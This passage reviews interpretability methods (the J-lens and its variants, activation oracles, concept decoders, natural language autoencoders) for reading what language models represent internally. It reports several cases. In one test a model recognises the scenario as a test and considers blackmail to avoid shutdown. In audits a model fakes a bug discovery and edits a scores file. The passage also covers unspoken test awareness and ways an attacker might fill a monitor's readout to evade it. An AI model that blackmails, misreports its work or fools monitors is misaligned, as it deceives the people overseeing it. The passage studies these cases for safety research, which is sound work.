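Wang, Xiong and Shu (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?*, applied this theory to four open-weight models. They wrote 500 pairs of scenarios, each pair about the same person and information. In one pair, for example, a doctor discusses a patient's depression either with a specialist to plan treatment or with friends at a dinner party. They then asked the model to judge each scenario from a privacy standpoint. Probes on the last token separated the two kinds of scenario perfectly at the best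 layer.

The study did not test a word-based classifier, so words such as "dinner party" could account for much of this result. Better evidence comes from ConfAIde, a set of privacy scenarios by other researchers. A probe trained only on the synthetic pairs reached an AUROC of up to 0.84 on those scenarios.

The models nevertheless often gave secrets away. Llama 3.1 8B disclosed private information in 42.5% of 200 role-play scenarios, although half of the scenarios permitted sharing. The four models leaked secrets in 24% to 39% of 270 ConfAIde scenarios involving confidences between several people.

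Wang and colleagues call this a privacy awareness gap, but they measured recognition and disclosure under different conditions. They probed activations after explicitly asking about privacy, whereas in the role-plays they asked only for a natural reply in character. A model may recognise a breach when asked about it but not consider privacy in conversation. Researchers would have to probe the model during the role-play to show that it recognises a secret while disclosing it.

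Steering gives some evidence that the privacy directions affect disclosure. Wang and colleagues computed separate directions for the type of information, the recipient and the terms of sharing. Adding all three to Llama 3.1 8B's activations reduced leaks on the ConfAIde scenarios from 24.1% to 2.6%, while adding any one alone raised leaks to between 53% and 63%. Adding all three also changed the activations more, and they found that steering in three directions at once can lower the general quality of replies.

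Bhardwaj, Kaya and colleagues (2026) found in *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs* that a secret in the context can remain readable in a model's activations while the model works on something else. Finding the secret there would therefore not be enough to predict a leak. A detector meant to predict disclosure needs training labels that record what the model did next. *PII Jailbreaking in LLMs via Activation Steering Reveals Personal Information Leakage* (2025) describes probes trained this way. The best one predicted from the prompt alone whether a Llama model would refuse or disclose personal information, with an AUROC of 0.89.

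## Reading activations as words with the Jacobian lens

A lens needs no labelled examples and ranks the model's whole vocabulary, so it can reveal a concept that nobody thought to look for. In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic published the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which can detect unstated concepts in middle layers where earlier lenses return mostly noise.

### From the logit lens to the J-lens

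A language model chooses its next token with a fixed output step. It rescales the last layer's activation to a standard size and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix W_U, which has one row of weights for each token in the vocabulary. The result is a score for every token:

scores = W_U norm(h_final).

The logit lens applies this step to the activation h(ℓ) from a middle layer:

logit lens scores = W_U norm(h(ℓ)).

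This assumes that all layers share coordinates, so that the direction for "spider" in the last layer also stands for "spider" in the middle ones. The assumption is plausible because layers only add to the residual stream, but the later layers also react to what is already there. If the rest of the text stays the same and g stands for everything the later layers add, then

h_final = h(ℓ) + g(h(ℓ)),

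and the logit lens leaves out g. Near the output, few additions are left and the lens works well. In early layers its lists are hard to interpret.

In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues called the logit lens "often brittle" and trained a matrix and an offset to correct it at each layer. Their tuned lens predicts the model's output more reliably, but this makes it less useful for finding the steps that lead to that output. In one example, a model had to identify Mars before it could answer a question about a colour. The tuned lens listed the answer, "red", from about 38% of the way through the layers, while the J-lens listed "color", then "Mars", then "red".

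Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, derived the J-lens by measuring how the later layers react. The Jacobian ∂h_final/∂h(ℓ) is a matrix of sensitivities. The entry in row i and column j gives the change in number i of the final activation for each unit of a very small change in number j of the earlier one. For the sum above, the Jacobian is

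∂h_final/∂h(ℓ) = I + ∂g/∂h(ℓ),

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. The logit lens amounts to using I alone.

The Jacobian for a single prompt mixes a concept's general effect with its use in that prompt. In a question about the number of an animal's legs, for example, a change towards "spider" makes "8" more likely, but in most texts it doesn't. Gurnee and colleagues therefore averaged the Jacobians over many positions in 1,000 prompts:

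J(ℓ) = the average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h(ℓ),t over all prompts and all positions t′ ≥ t.

Here t is the position of the activation, and t′ is the same position or a later one. The J-lens then applies the model's own output step:

J-lens scores = W_U norm(J(ℓ) h(ℓ)).

A word therefore ranks high if the activation tends to make the model say it, either now or later in the text.

A small example shows how the two lenses can give different results. Suppose an activation has two numbers, h = (3, 1), and the vocabulary has two words, "legs" with output weights (1, 0) and "spider" with (0, 1). The logit lens gives "legs" a score of 3 and "spider" a score of 1. The example leaves out the normalisation because it would divide both scores by the same number.

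Now suppose that the Jacobian has the rows (0.5, 0.4) and (0.7, 0.2) on one prompt and the rows (−0.1, 0.4) and (1.1, 0.4) on another. Their average has the rows (0.2, 0.4) and (0.9, 0.3). Multiplying it by h gives

(0.2 × 3 + 0.4 × 1, 0.9 × 3 + 0.3 × 1) = (1, 3),

so the J-lens ranks "spider" first. The later layers usually convert the first number into support for "spider", and the logit lens reads the activation before they have done so.

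Multiplying the output weights by the average Jacobian before applying them to h gives each word its own direction in the middle layer. For "spider", this J-lens vector is (0.9, 0.3), and its dot product with h is again 3. Each vector works like the weights of a linear probe, except that the weights come from the model's computation rather than from labelled examples. Once the matrix of these vectors is computed, a readout takes one matrix multiplication per layer.

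Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts. Each prompt required a known intermediate concept that did not appear in the text and was not the next word. On all six sets, the J-lens ranked these concepts higher than the other two lenses did, even when it was averaged over as few as ten prompts. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on two-step factual questions and larger on rhymes, arithmetic and misspelt words. A concept counted as found if it ranked high enough in any layer. This rule is generous, but it applied equally to all three lenses.

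A keyword search of these prompts would find none of the concepts, because the researchers chose concepts that the text does not name. They did not test a stronger baseline, in which a language model reads the prompt and names the concept. Such a model would probably do well, since many readers could say which animal spins webs. So the comparison shows which lens best recovers what a model has inferred, but not whether a reader could have inferred the same thing from the prompt.

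### Concepts that the text does not name

Some examples are harder for a human reader. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that "ERROR" appears in the readout when Claude processes code with a bug that nobody has pointed out. When Claude processes the letters of a protein sequence, the readout includes words for the protein's biological function, a connection that no keyword list could make. However, the sequence belongs to green fluorescent protein, which is so widely studied that the model may have recognised it instead of working out its function.

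In a third example, Claude Opus 4.5 searched the web for recent interpretability research during a safety test, and another AI system returned invented results in which Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team and deployed unsafe models. Opus 4.5 did not mention the results in its reply, so someone reading only the reply could not tell whether it had overlooked or distrusted them. At a position inside the results, words such as "fake", "injection" and "fraud" dominated the J-lens readout, which is evidence that the model distrusted them.

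The most useful example for separating meaning from vocabulary uses two nearly matched messages. A user reports taking either 1,000 mg of Tylenol, a normal dose, or 8,000 mg, a dangerous overdose, and adds that the pain is gone. Gurnee and colleagues read the activation at the word "is" in the remark about the pain. The lens's word list included "safe" and "safely" for the normal dose, and "dangerous" and "WARNING" for the overdose. The user expresses no worry in either message, and a surface detector would need a rule about this drug and dose to tell them apart.

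Before post-training, the same model's list included "pain" and "feels" for both doses. In ten other messages about hazards the user had not noticed, such as sanding old paint without a respirator, words for danger typically reached the top of the post-trained model's list while it was processing the message. In the model before post-training, they typically appeared only in the reply. These ten messages had no harmless counterparts, so only the dose example compares a dangerous message with a harmless one.

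### Signs that a model recognises a test

Companies test models in staged situations, and a model that recognises the staging may behave better than it otherwise would. In one such test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 works as an email assistant. The emails reveal that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down that day. Gurnee and colleagues found that "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the model's J-lens readouts before it had written anything. "Leverage" and "scandal" appeared as the model processed the emails about the affair, and "threat" and "survival" as it processed the news of the shutdown.

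To find out whether recognising the situation as a test affected the model's behaviour, the researchers removed the J-lens vectors for 28 words and word fragments such as "fictional", "scenario" and "simulation". The model then stated in its reasoning that the situation was a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%. Attempts at blackmail rose from 0 to 13 in 180 runs.

The drop in stated recognition is the weaker of these two results. J-lens vectors are directions that make a model more likely to say particular words, so removing the ones for "testing" and "scenario" could prevent the model from mentioning a test that it still recognises. That effect can't easily explain the blackmail. But the experiment compared the altered model only with the unaltered one. Removing 28 unrelated directions instead would have shown how much of the change came from disturbing the model in general. In most of the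 altered runs, Sonnet 4.5 still refused on ethical grounds.

The lens added less here than the phrase "unspoken recognition" suggests, because in 71% of the unaltered runs a reader could also learn from the model's written reasoning that it suspected a test. The activations revealed this before the model began to reason in words, and could in principle reveal it in the remaining runs too. Gurnee and colleagues also built a rough score for evaluation awareness from the words "fictional" and "simulation".

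Two cases from the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 involve deception. In one, the model failed to find a bug in a large codebase, so it decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. "Panic" appeared in the readout at the comma where its plan changed, and "fake" at the verb "add", before the model had written any word related to deception. In the other, the model was supposed to improve a system's performance but edited the file of scores instead. "Manipulation" appeared in the readout as the model typed the false values. The researchers read the word lists in the readouts by hand, alongside transcripts that already showed the misconduct, so we can't tell from these cases how often the same words appear in honest work.

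### Swapping one concept for another

Researchers can also use the J-lens vectors to change a concept and observe the effect. Unlike the two-dimensional example, a real model has far more words than numbers in an activation, so an activation can be written as a combination of J-lens vectors in many ways. Gurnee and colleagues looked for combinations of at most about 25 vectors with positive weights. The J-space is the set of all such combinations. The part of an activation that lies in the J-space never accounted for more than 10% of the variance, a measure of how much activations differ from one another. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* points out that the J-space is at best an approximation of the space the model uses for such concepts.

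A swap exchanges the amounts of two concepts in an activation. If the columns of V are the J-lens vectors of the two words, the researchers first find the coordinates c for which Vc comes closest to h. They then exchange the two coordinates, which gives c′, and compute

h′ = h + V(c′ − c).

Suppose the vector for "spider" is (1, 0, 0), the vector for "ant" is (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the activation is (2.3, 0.4, 5). The activation's first two numbers equal 2 times "spider" plus 0.5 times "ant". Swapping the two amounts gives 0.5 times "spider" plus 2 times "ant", so the activation becomes (1.7, 1.6, 5). The third number stays the same because both vectors are 0 in that position.

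Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet 4.5 answers "8". The lens readout includes "spider", although neither the prompt nor the answer contains that word. Swapping "spider" for "ant" in the activations changes the answer to "6". On 50 such two-step questions, swaps produced the matching new answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

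The vector for "spider" might already contain some of the answer "8", in which case swapping it for another animal's vector would just replace one answer with another. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers directly, at different depths. Swapping the animals took effect earlier than swapping the answers, by a median of 17% of the model's depth, which suggests that the model uses the animal to work out the answer.

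They next tested whether the J-space matters more than the rest of an activation. To get concept vectors without using the lens, they recorded the activation before the model's reply to "Tell me about" a concept and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. Only 6% to 7% of each vector's variance lay in the J-space. They then asked the model to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and to name it, and used different parts of the vectors to swap that item for another. A second test used the two-step questions.

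| Test | What counts as success | J-lens vectors | J-space part of a concept vector | Remainder | Remainder, with the J-space coordinates held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming an item | The new item is among the five likeliest answers | 88% | 59% | 5% | 0% |
| Two-step question | The matching answer is the likeliest | 60% | 61% | 28% | 6% |

J-lens vectors are defined by their effect on the words a model outputs, so their effect on the word it gives in the first row is expected. The researchers also rescaled all changes to the same length. In the original concept vectors, the remainder is nearly four times as long as the J-space part, because length grows with the square root of variance and √(93.5/6.5) is about 3.8. The 59% therefore shows that the J-space part is very effective for its length, but not that it produces most of the effect at its original length.

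The last column gives better evidence. When the researchers held the concept's J-space coordinates at their original values, the remainder's already small effect almost disappeared, so that effect came mainly through the J-space. The two-step questions also give better evidence than the naming test because the model never says the swapped concept when answering them.

Swaps worked better for some concepts than for others. In one test, the same exchange of countries, such as France for China, had to change the answers to several questions about the country. This succeeded in 42 of 48 trials, while swaps of number words succeeded in none of 48. Swaps failed mostly where the original concept was only weakly present in the readout, perhaps because the model represents small numbers in a way that doesn't match the vectors for number words.

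The lens can also list a concept that the model doesn't use for a given task. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its activations. The model then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. "Spanish" appeared in the readout for both tasks.

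A concept can also guide the model's behaviour without appearing in the readout, which is a greater problem for monitoring. For example, the model could continue a text with lines of the right width while no number appeared in the readout. When the researchers asked for the number of characters in a line, numbers appeared at twenty positions in the same text.

Gurnee and colleagues tested how much the model can do without the J-space by removing the ten most active J-lens vectors at every position across a range of layers. At the widest range, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, but the model still classified sentiment and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before. They therefore warn that the lens might not detect well-practised misbehaviour. Their paper is named after a neuroscientific theory of conscious access, and Dehaene and Naccache (2026) examine the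 comparison in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* Anthropic acknowledges that the results don't settle whether Claude feels anything.

### When a listed word is only an echo

A word may appear in the readout because the prompt mentioned it. An analyst who searches J-lens lists for "blackmail" could therefore flag texts that are merely about blackmail, just as a keyword search would.

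Gurnee and colleagues measured the effect by having models copy an unrelated sentence while the prompt told them what to hold in mind. With an instruction to concentrate on citrus fruits, "orange" topped the list in the middle of the word "crookedly". The researchers then compared four ways of bringing up a concept:

| What the prompt does | How often the concept tops the readout while the model copies |
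|---|---|
| Tells the model to concentrate on it | On most trials |
| Mentions it without any instruction | Almost as often |
| Tells the model not to think about it | About as often as after a mere mention |
| Calls it irrelevant to the task | Well below a mere mention |

These results are for naming members of a category and for mental arithmetic. The concept almost never appeared in the list when it was not mentioned, so the readout can respond to a change of instruction. But just mentioning a concept has nearly the same effect as an instruction to think about it. An instruction to avoid a concept also left it in the list about as often as a mention did, so the same word could reflect opposite attitudes.

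Checking that a word is absent from the text doesn't solve the problem either, because the word can still be an association with the words that are there. After a model had processed only the word "shark", its readout contained "whale", "submarine" and "ocean". After a few animals from a list of 80, the readout contained nearly all 80, including those still to come.

This makes the blackmail readouts harder to interpret. Emails about an affair and a shutdown could bring up "leverage" and "threat" by association, just as "shark" brings up "ocean". At the last position before the model's turn, the list included "murder" and "assassination". Gurnee and colleagues read this as the model considering coercion. But unaltered Sonnet 4.5 didn't attempt blackmail in any of the 180 runs, so treating these words as signs of an intention would have produced only false alarms.

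An instruction can put a false description of a text into the lens's readout, even when a linear probe still reflects what the text is. The researchers showed a model a piece of JavaScript and told it to imagine that the code was in Python. In this and three similar tests, the name of the imagined property rose in the readout, usually by several standard deviations. They also used a linear probe for that property, trained on real examples and with its J-space part removed. The probe's score barely changed in these tests, though real examples shifted it by three to six standard deviations.

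Conversely, a sentence in the past tense moved the tense probe by six standard deviations, but "past" stayed far down the J-lens list. An attacker who knew this might be able to fill a readout with harmless words by mentioning them, or try to keep a revealing word out by calling the subject irrelevant. Gurnee and colleagues tested neither strategy.

Words about the model's own state raise the same difficulty. When the post-trained model was told not to think of something, its readouts included a word beginning with "fail" on 93% of trials and "damn" on 82%, compared with 17% and 30% for the earlier version. Anthropic describes this as though the model noticed its own lapse, but the full paper is more cautious because the instruction might bring up such words whether or not the model fails.

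Some readouts do more than repeat words from the prompt. In one experiment, the model had to repeat its last choice or switch, depending on whether the result had made it "happy" or "sad". The prompt named both strategies, but only words for the appropriate one were strongly present in the readout. Swapping the two sets of words in the J-space reversed the model's choice. The two Tylenol messages also had very different readouts despite their nearly identical wording. To show that a word reflects an inference, researchers need to compare two texts that mention the same concepts when only one implies the conclusion.

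### Concepts longer than one token

The J-lens has one vector per token, so it can't list a concept that takes several tokens. In the blackmail test, "blackmail" appears only as "black". An analyst who knows the emails may guess the rest, but "black" could also be the start of "black coffee". Adding the vectors for the separate tokens doesn't help, because the sum is the same for "black hole" and "hole black".

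The template lens is one of two extensions that Gurnee and colleagues tried. They chose about 12,700 common words and had Claude write short passages that led up to each word without containing it. Each word's vector is the average activation at the end of its passages, corrected for what all the passages have in common. This lens listed "blackmail" as a whole word. Swapping the Tchaikovsky vector for the Beethoven vector also changed the model's answer about a composer's nationality from Russian to German. However, someone must choose the vocabulary in advance, and computing each word's vector takes a few hundred runs of the model.

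The oracle lens avoids a fixed vocabulary by training two additional models, one to propose phrases and one to turn them into vectors. On code that deletes dictionary entries while looping over them, it returned "delete keys while iterating", which is more informative than "ERROR".

Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, offer a method that needs less preparation for each model. Their Concept Lens has two steps:

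1. It takes words from the J-lens list as possible first tokens and has the model complete them into concepts, with the original text in the prompt. "Black" might become "black hole".
2. It puts each candidate into a new prompt that asks the model to remember it, followed by a sentence about Paris being the capital of France. The activations on that unrelated sentence, minus their usual values, give a vector for the candidate. The lens then scores how closely the vector's direction matches the original activation.

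The second step uses the same effect as the citrus test, in which a concept stayed readable while the model processed something unrelated. To check these vectors, Gong and colleagues split 500 single-token words in two, for example "airport" into "air" and "port", and built a vector for each word from its pieces. The new vector's closest match among the 500 original J-lens vectors was the right word in 98.0% to 99.8% of cases. Methods that used only the vectors of the pieces matched the right word in at most 66.8% of cases.

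The main test ran five open-weight models, with 8 to 70 billion parameters, on 2,400 prompts that described a concept of several tokens without naming it. Concept Lens ranked the right concept in its top ten for 36.6% of prompts on average, compared with 21.7% for the template lens. The figure rose to 54.5% with a modified J-lens called the R-lens. When the researchers added the right concept to the list of candidates, the method ranked it in the top ten for 80.2% to 98.8% of prompts. Most failures therefore happened because the first step never proposed the right concept.

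That first step also uses the original prompt. Given the prompt and the correct first token, the models completed 89.9% of the concepts. A sensible completion is therefore weak evidence about the activation, since the model could produce it by processing the text again. Only the second step links the concept to the activation, and its score doesn't depend on the probability the model assigned to the completion.

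Two of the examples compare pairs of texts. In the first, a model gave the same answer, "Noor is the youngest", to two similar puzzles, one of which contained a contradiction. Concept Lens ranked "contradiction between the statements" high for the faulty puzzle and "youngest person" high for the other. In the second, "humour or irony" ranked much higher when a speaker used a phrase sarcastically than when the speaker meant it. These comparisons are close to the task of detecting hidden meaning, but a few examples are not enough to estimate an error rate.

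### Why early layers are noisy

The J-lens produces mostly noise in roughly the first third of a model's layers. Barez and colleagues point out that its readouts move closer to the model's output in the last layers. It is therefore most useful in the middle layers.

Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, gave a mathematical explanation in August 2026. They treat the J-lens as an attempt to predict the average of the model's later final activations, f(h), from the activation h with a single matrix. The matrix that makes the smallest squared error, apart from a constant offset, is

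W* = Cov(f(h), h) Cov(h)⁻¹,

where Cov stands for covariance, which measures how numbers vary together. If the activations follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution, a result known as Stein's lemma implies that the average Jacobian equals W*.

A one-dimensional example shows why the distribution matters. Let f(h) = h³, which has slope 3h². If h is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, the average slope is 3, and the best-fitting straight line also has a slope of E[h⁴]/E[h²] = 3/1 = 3. If h is always either 1 or −1, the average slope is still 3, but the line through (1, 1) and (−1, −1) has a slope of 1, so the average Jacobian overstates the effect threefold.

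Even the best matrix makes errors when the later layers make f(h) a nonlinear function of h. Yan and colleagues measured both kinds of error on Qwen3-8B and found that they are smaller in layers closer to the output. This would explain why readouts from early layers fail, although early layers may also contain fewer concepts that a model could put into words.

The account also makes it harder to distinguish the J-lens from lenses fitted to a model's predictions. Gurnee and colleagues regard the J-lens as better because it measures causes, not correlations. But by Stein's lemma, the two approaches would give the same matrix if activations were normally distributed and both had the same target. Gurnee and colleagues' own template lens relies on this result, yet it sometimes skips to the final answer, as the tuned lens does. Either real activations must not be normally distributed, or the targets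 must differ enough to matter.

Yan and colleagues also found that a small share of position pairs dominates the average. Many of these pairs connect a position with itself or its immediate neighbours. Others involve a few positions that affect many later ones or draw on many earlier ones. Much of the readout therefore concerns the next few tokens, even though the formula covers everything the model might say later. Using only the 10% to 20% of positions with the largest Jacobians improved the recovery of intermediate concepts.

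Two other changes address the noise more directly. One is the R-lens, which changes the backward pass, the calculation that runs from the output back to earlier layers to obtain the Jacobians. Its new rules limit how errors grow during this calculation. *R-lens* reports clearer lists in early layers and some relevant concepts that the J-lens misses entirely, which fits the R-lens's higher score in Concept Lens.

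Ayonrinde and Lindsey presented the J++ lens in *Circuits Updates* in October 2026. It sorts the activations at each layer into clusters, computes an average Jacobian for each cluster, and combines the averages with learned weights. In practice, the weights mostly serve to discard clusters that give poor readouts. The J++ lens also uses the R-lens rules and filters out words that keep appearing without reason. It recovered intermediate concepts more reliably than either earlier lens, though they describe the work as preliminary. Because the result is still one matrix per layer, better averaging does not remove the limit of one token per concept or the effect of mentions, which need other remedies.

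### The failure on GPT-2

The J-lens does badly on GPT-2, a family of small OpenAI models from 2019. On the version with 124 million parameters, it ranked the model's own next token lower than the logit lens did at all 11 layers tested. On the version with 355 million, it did better than the logit lens at only one of 23 layers, where the ranks were 221 and 220. Fitting the J-lens on 150 text sequences instead of 30 hardly helped. Leaving out the first 32 positions of each sequence improved its typical rank in early layers from about 8,300 to about 400, but the logit lens's rank stayed between 1 and 43.

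Gurnee and colleagues would predict part of this failure. On Claude, too, the J-lens was the worst of the three lenses at predicting the next token. They consider this acceptable because a lens that shows the output early tends to obscure the steps before it. The logit lens also works unusually well on GPT-2.

This reply doesn't explain why the J-lens on GPT-2 was also worse at predicting tokens one to five places further ahead, where its average over later positions should have helped. On the larger version of GPT-2, the gap was wider for the more distant tokens. But neither measure tests whether the lens can detect unstated intermediate concepts, which is what Gurnee and colleagues built it to do, and models this small may form few such concepts.

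Results from somewhat larger models fit that explanation. *The Jacobian lens* reports that the J-lens recovered intermediate concepts better than the logit lens on a model with 0.8 billion parameters, mainly in the middle layers. But on the two hardest sets of prompts, both lenses scored close to zero, with 0.039 and 0.031 for rhymes and 0.053 and 0.003 for word associations. Gong and colleagues recovered concepts of several tokens on models at least ten times as large.

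## Translating activations into sentences

If "Russian" appears in a lens readout, the text might mention Russia, the user might speak Russian, or the model might be about to reply in Russian. A verbaliser describes the activation in sentences, so it can specify which of these applies, but its descriptions can be false. Researchers have tried several ways to make the descriptions match the activation.

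### Answering questions about an activation

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made a copy of the model they wanted to study, the target, and trained the copy to accept the target's activations as part of its prompt. The prompt gives a layer number, a few placeholder tokens and a question, such as whether the text expresses a positive sentiment. After the copy's second layer, they add one of the target's activations at each placeholder:

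h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖.

Here h is the oracle's own activation at the placeholder, v is the activation from the target, and ‖h‖ is the length of h. The formula rescales v to the length of h before adding it to h, so the original length of v does not affect the result. For example, h = (3, 4) has length 5, so v = (0, 20) becomes (0, 5) and the result is (3, 9).

The training data contained about a million examples of three kinds. Some were questions about instructions the target was following, such as to talk like a pirate. Others were yes-or-no questions made from seven existing classification datasets. In the rest, the oracle had to predict up to 20 tokens just before or after the ones whose activations it received. This last task can use any text because it needs no labels.

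The trained oracle can answer questions it was not trained on, even about altered versions of the target model. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to give bad advice on a subject such as finance or medicine. They gave the oracle the difference between the altered and original models' activations on an innocuous prompt. An auditing agent that used the oracle's answers scored 2 out of 5 on average, the score for identifying the subject of the bad advice. An earlier method did equally well but needed tuning for each task. The oracle could also extract secret words from models trained to hide them.

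An oracle can do more with an activation than a linear probe can, but this creates a risk that it will add its own inferences. Anthropic describes a model that has noticed several things about a user but has not concluded that the user is Irish. An oracle might draw that conclusion itself and report it as the target model's conclusion. Oracles also tend to answer even when they have little evidence, because they are not trained to express doubt.

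### Passing on a short list of concepts

Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, restricted what the verbaliser receives. Their encoder turns an activation a into

a′ = W_emb TopK(W_enc a + b).

An encoder scores the activation against 32,768 learned directions, keeps the 16 highest scores and sets the others to zero. The matrix W_emb turns the 16 scores back into a vector. A second language model, the decoder, receives this vector together with a question.

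The encoder resembles a TopK SAE, but it is trained for prediction rather than for accurately reconstructing the activation. Huang and colleagues cut web texts into three segments of 16 tokens. The encoder processed the target's activations on the middle segment, and the decoder was trained to predict the last segment. They then froze the encoder and trained the decoder to answer questions about what the target assumes about a user, such as marital status.

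The encoder never receives the question, so a leading question can't affect its list of concepts. The decoder never receives the original activation, so an analyst can look up the few concepts behind any answer. For example, Llama 3.1 8B usually cites the user's safety when it refuses a harmful request. When asked whether the model was more concerned about the user or itself, the decoder mentioned legal liability about half the time. In 48 of 50 refusals, the description of one of the most active concepts mentioned legal contexts.

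That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same description also covers full stops and references to future events, so the concept may be active on many harmless requests. The evidence is stronger for Llama's mistake of treating 9.11 as greater than 9.9. The decoder mentioned times and dates in about 30% of its answers, and concepts related to dates were among the most active in over 90% of cases. Researchers had already corrected the error by suppressing neurons related to dates.

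The decoder sometimes recognised the harmful purpose of disguised requests. When attackers presented a dangerous request as part of a dream, it identified the purpose 50% of the time, while every other method stayed below 30%. On another disguise, removing the decoder's 16-concept limit more than tripled its success rate, so the limit can exclude concepts needed to recognise the purpose.

In a further test, the prompt contained the answer to a difficult maths question, labelled as a top-secret shortcut. The decoder often revealed that the model was using the hint, while the model, when asked, tended to make up a clever calculation. The test shows that the decoder can describe how the model got its answer more truthfully than the model does. It doesn't show that the decoder can find something the text leaves out, because anyone with access to the prompt could see the hint.

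### Rebuilding an activation from its description

Natural Language Autoencoders need no questions with known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of the target together. One, the verbaliser, describes an activation h in a few short paragraphs. The other, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to produce the original activation. If its attempt is ĥ, the error is

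‖h − ĥ‖².

Training adjusts the reconstructor directly to reduce this error. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, which means it tries out descriptions and becomes more likely to repeat those that receive a high reward. A smaller error gives a higher reward. If a description that mentions a rhyme about a rabbit leads to an error of 0.2, and one that mentions a recipe leads to an error of 0.5, the verbaliser becomes more likely to write about the rhyme.

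To measure success, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average error) / (average squared distance of activations from their mean).

If activations lie at an average squared distance of 0.5 from their mean and the average squared error is 0.15, the fraction of variance explained (FVE) is 0.7. Always guessing the mean would give 0. The trained autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

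This objective does not require the description to be true or even readable, since the two copies could develop a private code. In some early runs, the descriptions turned into garbled text while the FVE kept rising. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text leading up to each activation. During reinforcement learning, they also penalised the verbaliser for moving too far from its starting point. To check for a hidden code, they paraphrased the finished descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

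With the reconstructor, researchers can also edit an activation by editing its description. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 had instructions stating that even numbers earned a reward, and a user asked it for an odd number. The model almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, rebuilt an activation from each version and added the difference to the model's own activation. This produced odd answers more often than adding a random vector did. Neither word names a number, so the edit can't have worked just by making a particular number more likely. However, the original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

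### An English message with a Russian reply

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in other languages. In the model's system card, a report on its testing, Anthropic gives an example in which the model replied in Russian to a user in distress. The user began, "Mom is sleeping in the next room and I'm sitting here drinking vodka", then added that it was 3 AM and they couldn't sleep, and mentioned feeling like dying.

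The obvious explanation is that the word "vodka" made the model think of Russia. But the verbaliser had already mentioned Russian at two earlier tokens:

| Token | Text up to that point | Part of the description |
|---|---|---|
| "next" | Mom is sleeping in the next | "the text opens with Russian" |
| "sitting" | The same, then: room and I'm sitting | "signals a user message in broken English, likely translated from Russian" |

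The activation at "next" can't depend on "vodka" because that word comes seven words later. The system card calls this verbaliser an activation oracle, but it wrote free-form descriptions without receiving a question.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also replaced "vodka" with "champagne" and left the rest of the message unchanged. The model still replied in Russian. This tests whether the word "vodka" triggered the Russian reply, because the two messages differ only in that word. If it had, the model should have replied to the second message in English.

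The token order shows that the early descriptions did not depend on "vodka", and the replacement shows that the reply did not depend on it either. Neither check rules out every surface cue, because the rest of the wording stayed the same. A classifier trained on translated messages might detect some of the same cues. It would also help to know how the model responds to "vodka" in a message that otherwise sounds like a native speaker's.

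The verbaliser could also have added the Russian idea itself. Anthropic had trained it from an early snapshot of Opus 4.6, so it could have shared the target's odd habit. But a sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature for Russia, which promotes words such as "Moscow", also became active at "next". An SAE's encoder is far simpler than a language model and has much less room to add associations, so the active feature is good evidence that the activation itself represented something Russian.

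To find the cause, the researchers examined five conversations in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. They ran the verbaliser throughout each conversation and searched its descriptions for language names. The language of the eventual reply kept appearing long before the model wrote a word in that language, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero. A general tendency to mention foreign languages could not produce this pattern.

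The model's guess came so early, and on so little evidence, that the researchers suspected faulty training data. If somebody had translated foreign prompts into English but left the replies untranslated, a model could predict the replies better by inferring the user's native language. The researchers later found training examples of this kind. Retraining the model without them would be the most direct way to test whether they caused the guess. Still, the descriptions led the researchers to a hypothesis that would have been hard to form from the transcripts alone.

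### Unspoken suspicions and a planted motive

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also estimated how often Opus 4.6 recognises a test without saying so. They took 50 random tokens from the model's response in each transcript and had the verbaliser describe the activation at each. A language model then checked the descriptions for signs that Opus recognised a test, and flagged the transcript if even one description showed them. The share of flagged transcripts exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations. On 7 of those 10, Opus never stated a suspicion in words.

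In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the measure flagged 26% of problems on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and 16% of runs in a test of whether the model takes destructive actions while coding. It flagged less than 1% of real conversations from users who had agreed to share their data.

The researchers chose 5% because the method flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions at Anthropic, both of them about designing evaluations. With so few sessions, the true rate could be as high as 14%, so results just above 5% mean little. Small errors also add up, because a transcript is flagged if any one of 50 descriptions is judged positive. If each description had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrongly judged positive, independently of the others, about 4.9% of transcripts would be flagged by mistake.

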